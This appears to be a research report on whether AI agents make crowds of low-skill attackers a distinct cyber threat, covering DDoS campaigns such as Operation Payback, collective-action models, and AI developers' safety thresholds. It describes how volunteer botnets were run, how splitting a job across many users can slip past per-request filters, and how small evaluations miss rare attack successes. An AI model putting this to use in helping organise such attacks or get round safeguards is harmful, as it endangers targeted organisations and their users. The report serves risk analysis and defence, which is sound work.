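# Mass participation by low-skill actors as an AI misuse threat

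## What the threat is and what would make it distinct

In a mass-participation cyberattack, many people with little technical skill lend their computers to a plan someone else made. A typical participant joins a chat channel, installs a program the organisers supply, and presses start. The computer then sends traffic to a website, such as a bank's or a ministry's. The participant did not write the program or choose the website, and probably could not explain how the program works. Campaigns of this kind date from the late 1990s. AI agents can now plan and carry out large parts of a cyberattack with little supervision, which raises the new question of whether a crowd using them is a separate and more serious danger, or whether an attacker who has them still has any use for a crowd.

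### Floods, botnets and volunteers

The crowd usually uses distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks. *Hacktivists* (2012), a paper about people who attack computer systems for a political cause, defines denial of service as an attack on the availability of a system. In a distributed attack, multiple parties do this at once. They don't have to break in, because a website can answer only so many requests at a time. When many machines send it far more than that, real users cannot get through.

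Most attackers who want traffic from thousands of machines hijack them. A botnet is a set of computers under one party's command, usually without their owners' knowledge. The Christian Science Monitor's *How pro-WikiLeaks hackers wage cyberwar without hijacking your computer* describes the usual method, in which malicious software takes over poorly guarded machines. It contrasts this with the "voluntary" botnet of Operation Payback, a campaign in defence of WikiLeaks whose supporters installed the program themselves. The organiser of a volunteer botnet doesn't have to infect computers, but does have to persuade people to join and to stay, since any of them can close the program.

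Volunteers hand over different amounts of control over their computers. *Cyber Attacks and Public Embarrassment* (2015) notes that the tools used by Anonymous, a loose hacktivist collective, did not give anyone full control of a user's computer, whereas a program that supporters of Israel ran against Hamas did. It also notes that some members of Anonymous took part only by contributing computing power.

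*Anatomy of DDoSia* (2025), an analysis of the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) by the security company Recorded Future, shows the division of labour most clearly. It separates "operators", who develop the attack tool and draw up the target lists, from "volunteers", who run the tool. The tool fetches the current target list from a server and starts the attack, so people with little or no expertise can take part. More generally, organisers build or supply the tool, choose targets or direct others, while participants run the tool or follow a call to act without choosing the strategy.

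A low-skill actor is a person who could not build or plan the attack alone. Not every participant fits that description, since a good programmer may join a flood out of conviction and press the same button as everyone else. A low-skill actor may also act without a crowd and turn to an AI system for help instead.

### What an AI agent adds

The program a volunteer runs repeats one kind of action against whatever addresses the server sends, and its traffic varies only according to settings the organisers chose beforehand. If defenders learn to filter that traffic, the program keeps sending it until an organiser changes something.

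An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without anyone approving each one. An agent framework is the software that connects the model to its tools, memory and other agents. In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, Sabin (2026) explains how two such frameworks work when criminals use them. A person names a target and an objective, such as getting into a company's network. The agents plan, search for weaknesses, test possible ways in and share what they find. When an attempt fails, they try something else, at any hour and without constant supervision.

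Unskilled people gain more than speed from AI agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that unskilled attackers used to need malicious code from more skilled programmers even to exploit a weakness that was already public. An agent can now write that code on demand and run it, which is part of the work an organiser used to do.

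The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the frameworks don't change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target, but do increase the speed and scale of attacks, with more organisations attacked by a wider variety of routes. These frameworks are mainly tools for breaking in, which takes only one working route. Crowds have mostly flooded targets with traffic, which takes volume, and an agent does not give a home computer a faster connection. It is therefore not obvious that agents help crowds do this.

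### The two usual threat models

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and what stands in their way. Discussion of AI misuse mostly relies on two. In one, a lone novice uses AI to do something dangerous that used to require an expert. In the other, a skilled group uses AI to do what it already knew how to do, but faster and against more targets.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of a threat actor from the sections on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction in twelve AI developers' safety policies, as they stood in April 2026. The policies describe both novices and experts. Amazon writes of a person with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, and Microsoft of a "low-skilled actor". Google DeepMind refers to "well-resourced state actors" for cyberattacks, and Meta uses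 the work of expert teams over a month or more as its benchmark. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor at all. None of the policies describes thousands of people who each do a little. The closest descriptions are Meta's "small cells" and Anthropic's "relatively small teams", both in passages about weapons.

Developers may have left crowds out of their policies because crowds have not seemed dangerous enough to include. The policies concern severe harm, and taking a website down for an afternoon falls far short of that.

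The usual measure of AI's contribution is also defined for a single person. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal advantage that a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. This definition works well for a novice but poorly for a crowd, because each participant may gain almost nothing while the group gains a good deal, and because many participants are not especially determined.

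In the mass-participation threat model, a few organisers and many low-skill participants carry out a common action, to which each participant contributes a small part. Lack of knowledge is a minor obstacle because the organisers supply the knowledge participants need. It is harder to find enough people and get them to act together before they lose interest or the target adapts.

### Three tests

The label is worth having only if it picks out something that the two usual models miss. Three tests bear on that.

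**The numbers test.** Does the harm depend on the number of participants rather than on the ablest of them? Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of independent attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. Suppose 1,000 novices each attack a different company, one in a hundred succeeds, and a success costs the victim $10,000. The expected harm is $100,000, and it doubles if the number of novices doubles. Numbers clearly matter here. But each novice is a complete attacker, and stopping one of them prevents that person's attack and no other.

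Now suppose that the 1,000 people join a single flood. They make one attempt between them, so N is 1. The size of the crowd, k, enters through the other two terms:

E[H] = N × P(k) × h(k)

When k = 1, the result is close to zero because one home computer cannot overload a serious website, but the site goes down when k is large enough. A threat passes the numbers test when the result depends mainly on k in this way. Existing risk models do not usually account for this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) includes the number of actors as a factor, but combines it with the number of attempts each actor makes, which again treats every actor as an independent attacker.

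*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) draws a similar distinction for dangers on a far larger scale. It separates a "Type-1" vulnerability, where a technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, from "Type-2b", where a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. No DDoS attack is that destructive, but the distinction still applies, and so does a point about motive. When one person can do great harm, the worry is the rare individual who wants to, whereas harm that needs many people depends on an action that appeals to ordinary motives, such as money, status or convenience.

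Technical skill can reduce the number of people an attack needs. *Hacktivists* describes a technique that generates 8.5 times the traffic of an ordinary DDoS attack, so 1,000 people could produce a flood that would otherwise take 8,500. Some software weaknesses let a single attacker shut down a service. Some have also long suspected that volunteers were never the main force. David Dittrich, a denial-of-service specialist at the University of Washington, told The Christian Science Monitor that even 10,000 computers would not seriously trouble Visa or Mastercard, and that success required the owners of conventional botnets to join in. If he is right, some famous crowd attacks would not meet the test of depending on numbers.

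Safeguards that judge one user at a time may miss this threat. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that content filters, refusals and similar measures work best against a single harmful request, and much less well when harm emerges over a long sequence of actions or from several agents working together. The argument is about agents, but it extends to people. If a hundred users each ask for one harmless-looking piece of a larger job, a filter that checks each request separately has no reason to refuse any of them.

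Investigations after the fact often work account by account too. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Someone who contributes a small part of an attack would presumably score low on all three. But hundreds of accounts that paste in the same instructions and name the same target could be easier to spot than one careful criminal, provided someone compares the accounts. That comparison is impossible when participants run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the developer's oversight.

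One test of whether the threat is distinct is whether it calls for different responses. Much defensive advice is sound however many people are behind an attack. For example, FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a notice of 5 December, recommends that organisations automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems, because the new attacks move faster than staff can. Mass participation does give defenders some further openings. A platform could close the recruitment channel, participants might be talked out of taking part, and all of them depend on an organiser. It also makes attribution (establishing who carried out or directed an attack) harder, since identifying a hundred participants may reveal little about the organiser.

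The tests can give different results. A crowd that adds nothing to the damage would fail the numbers test, but it might still give its organiser cover, which would require a different response from investigators.

### Two rival expectations

AI agents may multiply what each member of a crowd can do. In a traffic flood, every participant does the same thing. With an agent, each participant could take on a separate task, such as examining one organisation and reporting any weakness, and the organiser could hand out goals instead of addresses. Defenders would then face many different attempts rather than one pattern of traffic. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports a warning from the security company CrowdStrike that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous within a year. CrowdStrike also found that the attacker's budget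 for using AI models is the main limit on scaling such campaigns, and that engineering difficulty matters less. Participants could ease that limit by lending their paid access to a model, as they once lent their bandwidth.

The opposite expectation is that AI agents let one person do without a crowd. Organisers recruited people because they lacked machines and hands, but recruiting requires publicity, which also reaches the police and the target. A single operator who directs agents doesn't need to recruit and so avoids this exposure. The FBI has warned that one framework lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*), and Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator whose twelve agents targeted organisations in eleven countries. A single operator may not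 need donors to pay for the models either, since attackers have stolen access to AI models and used it to power further attacks, according to Sabin. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an online environment in which 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each, which gives a sense of the possible ratio of agents to people. It warns that authorship and accountability become much harder to trace when machines act on that scale for a small number of humans.

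The threat depends heavily on how far an agent makes up for a lack of skill, and the evidence on this conflicts. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a network equipment company, concludes in *Keep going bro, you've got this* that an actor's skill largely determines how effectively they can use AI. If so, agents would add less in the hands of a thousand novices than in the hands of one expert. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill only weakly predicted the other components of their risk score (a correlation of 0.28), which suggests that a lack of skill may limit novices less. But their most dangerous actor stood out for the ability to orchestrate agents through a whole operation, which in a crowd is the organiser's job. Murray and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios. Their results suggest no consistent tilt towards low-skill or high-skill attackers, and the researchers advise against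 relying on the exact numbers.

Both expectations could also be right, for different kinds of attack. Someone who wants to steal data has little reason to involve strangers if agents can do the work. A political campaign may want strangers to take part even if agents could do the work. Experts who spoke to The Christian Science Monitor suspected that Operation Payback's volunteers served mainly to give the impression of a mass uprising. An organiser with that aim would have to find real people or fake them convincingly.

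## Theory: how many small contributions add up to harm

How much harm a crowd can do depends on how its members' efforts combine. Economists have studied this for public goods, such as sea walls, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. They traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution decides the result, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people pursue a single prize and one success secures it for everyone.

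Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied the three rules to computer security and illustrated them with a city's defences. If the strength of the wall depends on the total work of its builders, so does the city's safety. If the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the builder who did least. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its safety depends on the best builder.

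Attackers and defenders can face opposite rules in the same contest. A company may be only as safe as its most careless employee, in which case an attacker needs just one success. The weakest-link rule matters less within a crowd of attackers, since a participant who stays away doesn't stop the others. The sum rule covers both additive cases, in which each contribution does some harm, and threshold cases, in which nothing happens until the total passes a limit. For crowds, it is more useful to treat these two separately, alongside best-shot cases, in which one success is enough.

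### Three worked examples

The examples below use invented numbers, and each starts with 4,000 recruits.

A DDoS attack is a threshold case. Suppose a website can handle 100,000 requests a second and each participant's computer sends 50. The organisers need 2,000 computers running at once to reach that limit. They have 4,000 recruits, but only 10% are active at any one time. Those 400 people send 20,000 requests a second, a fifth of what the site can handle, so the attack has no effect.

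When a crowd is close to the size needed to bring the site down, a small increase in recruits greatly raises the chance of success. If each recruit independently has a 10% chance of being active, a crowd of 19,000 has about a 1% chance of bringing the site down at a given moment, and a crowd of 21,000 has about a 99% chance. Real recruits would not act independently, because they respond to the same call. An organiser who can get everyone to act at the same moment needs far fewer recruits.

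Separate break-ins are an additive case. Suppose the 4,000 recruits each attack a different small company, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success costs the victim $50,000. The expected result is four break-ins and $200,000 of damage. Each recruit who drops out reduces the expected damage by $50, whatever the others do.

In a best-shot case, all 4,000 try to get into the same organisation, and one success is enough because whoever gets in can copy the data for everyone. The chance of at least one success is

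1 − (1 − 0.001)^4000 ≈ 98%

The three cases respond very differently when most of the recruits fail to turn up:

| | All 4,000 take part | Only 400 take part |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: flooding one website | The site goes down | The site stays up |
| Additive: attacking different companies | 4 break-ins expected | 0.4 break-ins expected |
| Best shot: attacking one organisation | 98% chance of success | 33% chance of success |

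The 98% figure holds only if the tries are independent. If everyone asks the same AI model for a plan and follows the same method, a defence that stops one person will probably stop the rest. If the 4,000 tries amount to only 40 independent ones, the chance of at least one success falls to about 4%.

In the additive case, relying on one model instead makes break-ins happen rarely but in large numbers. Suppose the recruits fall into 40 groups of 100, and the members of each group succeed or fail together. The expected number of break-ins is still four, but about 96% of the time there are none, and otherwise there are usually a hundred.

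The best-shot formula counts tries rather than people. One expert with a 10% chance of success has the same chance as about 105 of these novices combined. A single operator whose agents make 4,000 independent tries has the same 98% chance as the crowd. Other people are useful mainly if they bring variety the operator's agents lack, such as a different model or inside knowledge of the target.

### Why agents could loosen the need to act together

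When a traffic flood stops, the site recovers, so 400 people on Monday and another 400 on Tuesday never have the effect of 800 at once. In a search for weaknesses, though, effort can accumulate over days, because each new try adds to the chance that someone has found a way in.

Suppose a different 400 of the 4,000 recruits are active on each of ten days. If they flood the website, they fail on all ten days. If they use agents to look for a way into one organisation, they make 4,000 tries in total, and their chance of success rises from 33% after the first day to 98% after the tenth. This again assumes that the tries are independent. It also assumes that the organisation doesn't notice the early attempts and improve its defences, though it would have some time to do so over ten days.

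Agents can also run while their owners sleep or work, as flooding programs can. But a flooding program contributes only while enough others are running, whereas an agent can do useful work alone and report it later. Agents therefore give organisers a reason to choose attacks that don't require everyone to take part at once, though they don't reduce the number of computers a flood needs.

### Why people join, and why they might not

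The examples so far assume that the 4,000 people have already been recruited. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue aims that all their members share. Each member benefits from success whether or not they helped, and one person's help rarely changes the outcome, so members are tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Olson expected large groups to overcome it mainly through coercion or rewards that only participants receive.

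Suppose the flood needs 2,000 active participants and has 20,000 recruits, each with a 10% chance of being active. These are close to the best odds a potential participant could have of making a difference, but one more participant tips the balance only if exactly 1,999 others are active, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. If a supporter values the site's collapse at $20, joining has an expected value to them of 19 cents. They will stay out if they put the trouble and legal risk at $1.

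In Varian's model, each person chooses an effort x to maximise

P(F) × v − c × x

where F is the combined effort, P(F) the chance of success, v the value of success to that person, and c the cost to them of each unit of effort. Varian had in mind people who keep a system running, but the same algebra applies to people who want it to fail. When efforts add up, the person with the highest ratio of v to c does all the work and everyone else free rides. If the members are identical, their total effort stays the same however large the group becomes.

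In this model, AI would lower c. The most motivated person would then do more, and the others would still do nothing. Taken literally, the model suggests that AI strengthens the single operator without enlarging the crowd. However, it assumes that one person can supply unlimited effort, which is unrealistic for a flood because a home internet connection has a fixed capacity. A person who directs AI agents is also limited by the cost of running the models, but can raise that limit by spending more.

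Varian also considers a contest between one attacker and one defender. The outcome depends on the ratio of each side's costs to what the attacker could gain or the defender could lose. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort they can. A modest fall in the attacker's costs could therefore cause a shift from no attacks to constant attacks. AI can also reduce the defender's costs, so the model's outcome depends on whose costs fall further.

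*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) points out that people free ride much less than the traditional theory predicts. Its experiments confirmed that free riding depends on how contributions combine, and is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. If attackers behave similarly, it will be hardest to keep a crowd working on attacks that one capable person can carry out alone.

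Whether someone joins also depends on what other people do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which treats joining a riot, for example, as a yes-or-no decision. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must take part before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

Suppose 100 people have joining thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 starts, the person at 1 follows, and eventually all 100 join. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would act alone. The two groups are almost identical, so the different results don't show that one was angry and the other content. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models Revised* that the group that mobilises completely has a high average threshold of 49.5, while a group with a much lower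 average may do nothing because none of its members will go first.

AI could lower several of the costs that keep people out:

- **Learning.** A participant could ask an AI system for help instead of waiting for an organiser to answer.
- **Time and attention.** An agent could keep working after its owner has lost interest.
- **Being early.** People respond to the number of participants they can see, and AI could supply convincing fake ones. In the altered group above, a single fake participant would be enough to set off the other 99.

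It is less clear that AI lowers people's risk of arrest or their reluctance to harm strangers. It may raise the legal risk, since a participant who uses a commercial model leaves records with its provider. Access to a capable model may also cost money, whereas a volunteer in a traffic flood already has an internet connection. AI seems more likely to bring in people who were willing but found taking part too much trouble than people who were afraid or opposed.

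### A few people doing great damage, or many doing a little

Bostrom's "vulnerable world" typology sorts technologies that would by default devastate civilisation into four types. He defines devastation as killing at least 15% of the world's population or more than halving global GDP for over a decade. In Type-1, individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. In Type-2a, powerful actors such as states can cause mass destruction and have strong incentives to do it. In Type-2b, very many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who expect it to be beneficial cause a disaster by accident.

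The typology helps separate two things that "mass participation" could mean. Both Type-1 and Type-2b can involve many people. In Bostrom's example of Type-1, hundreds of people independently destroy a city each. The two types differ in how much damage each person does and how unusual a person has to be to want to do it.

A traffic flood resembles a small-scale Type-2b case, since each participant does very little and may think of it as a protest. Thousands of novices who each used an agent to break into a hospital would be closer to Type-1. If AI moves crowds toward Type-1, each participant becomes more dangerous, but fewer people may be willing to take part. Someone who would lend a computer to an online protest might well refuse to disrupt a hospital. The effect on total harm depends on whether harm per person rises faster than the number of participants falls.

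Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and warns of the dangers of relying too much on governance to counter such a trend.

### Whose misuse AI developers' thresholds describe

AI developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A threshold might be based on what one user could do with the model's help, or on the total harm from all its users.

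OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has elements of both. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The High threshold for cybersecurity doesn't specify an actor. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's stated concerns include the total volume of attacks.

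The higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. At this level, OpenAI is concerned about catastrophe from "unilateral actors". In September 2026 it designated a model called Astra as the first to reach this level, according to its *Path to Astra*. The company had by then begun rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so these definitions may change.

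OpenAI addresses its legal obligations, including those under California law, in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from "a single incident". The second of its three tiers for cyberattacks describes substantial help to "small organizations". The lowest tier includes coordinated campaigns against several organisations as an example.

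Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses similar language for weapons. Its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons concerns "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". The policy recommends that developers show convincingly that their models do not greatly raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by "individual users" or "relatively small teams".

This wording doesn't make clear whether the policy covers the total risk from all users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 million users, and each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe rises from one in a billion to two in a billion. No single user has become noticeably more dangerous, yet the expected rate has doubled from one catastrophe every ten years to one every five. The policy covers this increase only if "individual users" means all users taken together rather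 than each one separately. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on the actions of many AI developers, but it does not apply the same reasoning as explicitly to many users.

Zhang found that Google DeepMind's policy on cyberattacks refers to well-resourced state actors, who are very different from a crowd of novices.

### Do these thresholds already cover crowds?

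There is a reasonable case that capability thresholds also protect against mass misuse. Once a model crosses a threshold, the resulting safeguards apply to all its users, whether they act alone or with thousands of others. A model that can't help one novice break into a company is also unlikely to help 4,000 of them. Developers may also get some warning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract notice before large-scale misuse does.

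This argument is fairly convincing for separate break-ins. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers automation that would let thousands of novices attack companies, even if none of them causes a disaster alone. Early warning is less dependable, since the commentary's point applies especially to models that a developer can withdraw, and open-weight models can't be withdrawn.

The frameworks' definitions of severe harm could still exclude the harm done by most crowds. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If each break-in caused $50,000 of damage, it would take four million to cause $200 billion. It would take 20,000 to reach the $1 billion threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but they would have to count as a single incident, and attacks by unconnected people on unconnected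 companies probably would not.

Small tests can miss the risk from best-shot attacks. Suppose a model gets a novice through a particular attack once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who runs 100 trials has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes and may conclude that the model can't do it. But a crowd that makes 4,000 independent tries will very probably succeed at least once. OpenAI partly allows for this kind of error by treating one-off test results as a lower limit on what a model can do.

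The thresholds are least suited to floods. A flood doesn't require a model that can defeat good defences, and OpenAI tracks only dangers that people could not have brought about with the tools of 2021, but volunteer floods long predate that year. Organisers of a flood lack people, so an AI system may help them most by recruiting.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it now relies on usage rules and investigations. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does include harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. A model could therefore be very good at talking strangers into joining an attack without coming near any of OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds.

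## How volunteer campaigns recruited and directed people

Organisers were persuading strangers to join attacks long before AI systems could help. Each recruit has to decide whether to take part, what to attack, and when to start and stop. Since 1998, organisers have taken over more of these decisions, including, in one campaign, the decision to take part.

### FloodNet and Estonia

In 1998 the Electronic Disturbance Theater, an activist group that supported Mexico's Zapatista rebels, held online protests with FloodNet, a program that ran inside a web page. Supporters opened the page at an announced hour and left it open while the program requested pages from the target website every few seconds. In *The Coming Swarm*, Sauter (2014) counts thirteen of these protests in 1998, against sites that included the Pentagon's and the Mexican president's. They drew up to 18,000 participants.

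The organisers chose the targets and the times, usually two hours in the morning and two in the afternoon, but supporters had to join in themselves, and each could also add a message. If someone typed "human_rights", the target's server recorded that it could not find human rights, although probably only a system administrator would read this. The group refused to multiply the traffic with a botnet because the organisers wanted each person to count for one computer, though some hackers thought this inefficient. The organisers also warned supporters that the authorities would collect their internet addresses, and compared this to having one's picture taken at a street protest.

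The attacks on Estonia in 2007 were much less organised, at least at first. In late April the Estonian government began moving the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial, out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed in the streets, and Estonians called the online attacks a riot too. *'Ragtag' Russian army shows the new face of DDoS attacks* (Goodin, 2008) describes a Russian-speaking blogger who called Estonian officials fascists and urged readers to attack government servers. Posts like this one included a ready-made script and told readers when to start and stop it. In an interview quoted in Global Voices' *Russia, Estonia* (2007), the botnet specialist Gadi Evron said that many of the attacks came from a mass of home users who typed simple commands by hand.

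NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia* divides the campaign into two waves. Uncoordinated attacks on the websites of the president, parliament, police and news media began on 27 April. A more sophisticated wave, which also hit banks and used rented botnets, began on 4 May. It peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates victory in the Second World War, and stopped abruptly on 19 May. The home users were therefore only some of the attackers, and probably the less capable ones.

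Rain Ottis ran the cyber defence section of an Estonian military training centre at the time, and afterwards studied how such volunteers organise. Ottis (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Offensive Volunteer Cyber Militia*, describes three models:

- **The forum** is open to anyone, and most members are anonymous. It can form within hours of a provocation and grow very large.
- **The cell** is a small group of skilled hackers who know and trust one another. It is more capable than a forum, but the need for trust keeps it small.
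- **The hierarchy** has a chain of command, like a military unit.

A major weakness of the forum is that nobody can give orders. Experienced members post tools and instructions, and everyone else decides whether and how to use them. Some may attack people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The organiser of a campaign like the one against Estonia could publish a target and a starting time but could not make anyone comply.

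Software got around this, because a program can follow instructions that the person running it never sees. In the winter of 2008–09, a group of Israeli students called Help Israel Win released a program that connected supporters' computers to a server the students controlled. It ran in the background and offered users no options. According to Sauter, about 1,000 computers were connected at one point. Two years later, the same idea reached many more people.

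### Operation Payback

Operation Payback began in September 2010 as a dispute about file sharing. The head of Aiplex, an Indian company, had admitted that film companies often hired it to stop piracy. Members of Anonymous concluded that two American trade bodies, one for film studios and one for record companies, had paid Aiplex to attack The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. Sauter considers this far from clear, but participants and the press accepted the story, which was enough to start a campaign. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman, whom Sauter cites, believes that one person with a botnet carried out the first strike on Aiplex. Collective attacks on the trade bodies followed.

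On 28 November WikiLeaks and several newspapers began publishing leaked American diplomatic cables. Within days Amazon stopped hosting the WikiLeaks website, and PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and others refused to process donations to it. The campaign then took up WikiLeaks' cause. On 6 December Anonymous attacked PostFinance, a Swiss bank that had also cut WikiLeaks off, and over four days it went on to attack more than a dozen sites.

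Participants used a program called the Low Orbit Ion Cannon, or LOIC, named after a weapon in a video game. The security company Imperva said activists had taken over a tool meant for testing how well a website copes with heavy traffic. Sauter suspects that testing was only ever a cover story. Because the code was public, various programmers released their own versions.

The basic version of LOIC required each user to enter the target and press a button, so organisers had to tell thousands of people what to attack. They announced targets in chat rooms and on Twitter, where one organiser's account named a PayPal address and added, "We are currently FIRING!" Anyone who missed a change of target would keep attacking the old one. Organisers also depended on accounts that Twitter could close.

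One popular version added a mode called "hive mind", which connected the participant's computer to a chat server where organisers could set the target for every connected copy at once. *WikiLeaks Supporters’ Attacks Show Power of Opt-in Botnets* (Prince, 2010) reports that a hacker added this central control as Twitter accounts were going offline, so that users no longer had to think about where to point the attack.

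Hive mind mode also required much less of participants. FloodNet supporters had to be at their computers at the right hour, whereas a LOIC user could switch on hive mind and go to work or to bed. *Foot Soldiers for Wikileaks* (Dwyer, 2010) reports that the online instructions told participants to "sit back and enjoy!"

In return, participants gave up their say over the target. A researcher at the security company Sophos told Prince that the organisers could now attack any site, not only the one a user had agreed to. Sauter argues that organisers who run a volunteer botnet have a duty to keep members informed, get their consent before major changes, and tell them how to leave, but the software did not require any of this.

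### How Payback grew so fast

According to Imperva figures reported by Dwyer, people downloaded LOIC 700 times on 6 December and more than 27,000 times on 9 December. The total for the week passed 43,000.

Sauter's longer-run figures for one version of the program show that downloads rose with each of the campaign's two triggers. The program had 5,318 downloads in August 2010, before the campaign began, 61,936 in September and 116,988 in December. Half of the December downloads came during the five days of attacks on behalf of WikiLeaks.

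Many people who downloaded LOIC may never have used it. Security experts who spoke to Dwyer thought several thousand people had lent their computers to the campaign, which would be a fraction of those who downloaded the program. The campaign's chat rooms grew by a larger factor than that week's downloads, from an average of about 70 people to over 7,000, though this figure comes from a single member of Anonymous. These counts don't show how much of the traffic the volunteers supplied, but measurements and interviews can help settle that.

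Much of the recruitment came through publicity. Attacks on famous companies made the news, and Sauter notes that much of the coverage explained LOIC well enough to serve as a tutorial. A video guide uploaded in mid-November had over 80,000 views by 12 December. Facebook took down a page organisers were using, but by then the instructions were available in many other places.

Sauter also finds signs of a widening audience in the program's jokes. An older version of LOIC contained obscure jokes from 4chan, the message board where Anonymous began. The version with hive mind replaced them with "U dun goofed", a catchphrase that had spread across the wider internet that summer. The phrase suited an attack better because it meant the target had made a mistake, and newcomers who had never visited 4chan would recognise it.

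Newcomers got bad advice about the risk of arrest. One widely available guide put the chances at "next to zero" and suggested blaming a virus. Other instructions claimed that the police could not arrest everyone if thousands took part. The technology site Gizmodo told its readers that a server under attack generally would not record who was attacking it. But LOIC did not hide its users' IP addresses, and investigators later found participants through PayPal's extensive records. Experienced members might have recognized that the advice was wrong, but most of the people who had joined that week had no way of knowing.

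This differs markedly from 1998, when FloodNet's organisers put the risk of identification at the top of their warning. They wanted the authorities to treat their supporters as protesters, and they used their own names. Anonymous denied that states had any right to police the internet, so it had less reason to prepare people for a confrontation with the authorities. A frank warning would presumably also have slowed recruitment.

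### From volunteers to bystanders

People usually joined Operation Payback by installing a program, although by December 2010 one version of LOIC ran in a web page and needed no installation. Imperva's *The Anatomy of an Anonymous Attack* describes a 2011 campaign in which Anonymous used a similar page. Imperva observed the whole attack because its equipment was protecting the target, a large organisation that it does not name.

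The campaign lasted 25 days, and organisers spent the first 18 recruiting. They put up a website to justify the attack and promoted it on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. Then 10 to 15 skilled hackers spent several days looking for a way to steal data. When they found none, they called on the unskilled supporters to flood the target's site. Many of them only had to open a particular web page on a computer or phone and leave it open.

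The skilled hackers turned to the crowd only because they had not found a way in themselves. Imperva gives a ratio of about ten laypeople to each hacker, which would put the crowd at 100 to 150 people, but it also reports that several hundred to a few thousand people took part in the flood.

A web page can make a visitor's browser join an attack without the visitor's agreement. In January 2012, after the US Justice Department shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload, Anonymous retaliated against music industry and government websites. Members spread links to a web version of LOIC on Twitter, Facebook and Tumblr. Charman Anderson (2012), in *Anonymous fooled bystanders into taking part in Megaupload revenge attacks*, explains that many of the links looked innocent. People who clicked to find out about the protest discovered that their browser was already attacking someone. URL shorteners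 made it harder to see where a link led.

Anonymous announced that 5,635 people had used LOIC in the attacks but didn't say how many had meant to, so the number is a poor measure of support. While a bystander had the page that ran LOIC open, their computer was more like part of an ordinary botnet than a volunteer one.

The trick angered some members, who thought of their attacks as sit-ins. One told *Wired* that it was "despicable" to prey on people who might end up in jail. Jennifer Granick, a defence lawyer, said that people who took part without knowing it had generally committed no crime, but Graham Cluley of Sophos doubted that they could count on being believed. Adrian Chen of Gawker argued that the trick made the attacks more effective but largely meaningless, since their political force had come from people who took part knowingly.

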